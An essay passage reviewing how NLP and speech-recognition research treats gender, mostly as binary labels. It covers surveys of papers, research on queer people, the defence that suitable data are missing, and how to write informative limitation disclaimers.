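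These figures may make the field look better than it is, because people who study gender bias have more reason than most to think about gender. The figures also mostly concern people mentioned in texts. Only six of the 176 papers used the gender of a text's author as evidence. Annotators inferred the author's gender in the first five of these, and the texts' authors stated their own in the most recent.

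Speech researchers seem to have been no further ahead. In Sanchez and colleagues' review of papers from 2013 to 2023, 86% treated gender as binary, and researchers often used "gender" without making clear what they meant.

Researchers have since paid more attention to queer people, according to Weber and colleagues. They examined 86 papers from the ACL's online archive that explicitly discuss queer people, and found that such papers had become more numerous in recent years. About 77% of the papers covered English, and 25 dealt with pronouns. Most pointed out bias in existing systems, but few offered a remedy or involved queer people in the research. They also note that researchers often blame biased training data but pay little attention to how the data is obtained.

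The only speech recognition project on queer voices that researchers found is a recurring competition in India to recognise the speech of under-represented groups, including transgender people. None of the competition's papers discussed gender. Interest has grown elsewhere in speech research, and Interspeech held a special session on queer and transgender speech in 2025.

Because Weber and colleagues selected papers about queer people, their survey doesn't show how many other researchers still use only two genders. Zhang and colleagues used binary labels in their 2026 test of Dutch speech recognisers, as did Sebo and colleagues in their test of name-based tools that year. There is more research on queer people than before, but nobody has repeated Devinney and colleagues' count on recent papers to find out whether ordinary practice has changed too.

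### Two labels and a disclaimer

Many researchers write in a footnote or limitations section that gender isn't binary, then use only two gender labels throughout the study. Devinney and colleagues object that this can make inclusion look like an afterthought. One paper they cite recommends considering non-binary genders in future work but defines bias as prejudice toward "one gender over the other". The team that kept two values to match existing datasets said this was not a rejection of non-binary gender, but Devinney and colleagues argue that it was, whatever the reason.

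The researchers' usual defence is that no suitable data exist. One team explained that its method relied on "he" and "she", that it could not easily add singular "they", and that its data had too few examples of pronouns such as "ze". Others had only binary statistics. Some tried to include "they", but their models often treated it as plural, so the results weren't comparable with those for "he" and "she".

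Devinney and colleagues had a similar problem. They wanted to study how news articles portray different genders, but the articles contained almost nothing about non-binary people. The category they had intended for non-binary people ended up containing groups of women and men. Because they checked early, they had time to collect other texts with enough material about non-binary people.

Their experience shows that missing data can be a reason to look further, but not every team can do this. Someone who reuses a ten-year-old speech dataset can't add answers to a question that nobody asked, and guessing which speakers are non-binary would be worse than admitting that the labels don't show it. Missing data is a much weaker defence for a team creating a new dataset, because that team chooses what to ask.

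Some English speech data now exist, but too few to detect a small gap in error rates, even if a team combines Casual Conversations V2 with MAGES. Some of the shortage results from reasonable efforts to protect speakers, such as PTMV's terms, and researchers shouldn't treat every restriction as an obstacle to remove.

There will always be people who don't want a label. Weber and colleagues defend "critical refusal", which includes leaving the gender question on a form blank, so researchers shouldn't always try to fill in a missing answer.

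Devinney and colleagues praise a two-label study by Falenska and Çetinoğlu for explaining exactly why it is limited to two genders and for returning to the question of non-binary people throughout. A useful disclaimer should also say what the study can't find out because of its labels. For example, "The dataset offered only M and F. Non-binary speakers may be in either group, and we can't tell whether the recogniser works worse for them" is more informative than "We recognise that gender is not binary", which gives no information about the results. Researchers should describe their findings as a comparison of speakers labelled M and F, and not claim in the abstract that the system works equally well for all genders.
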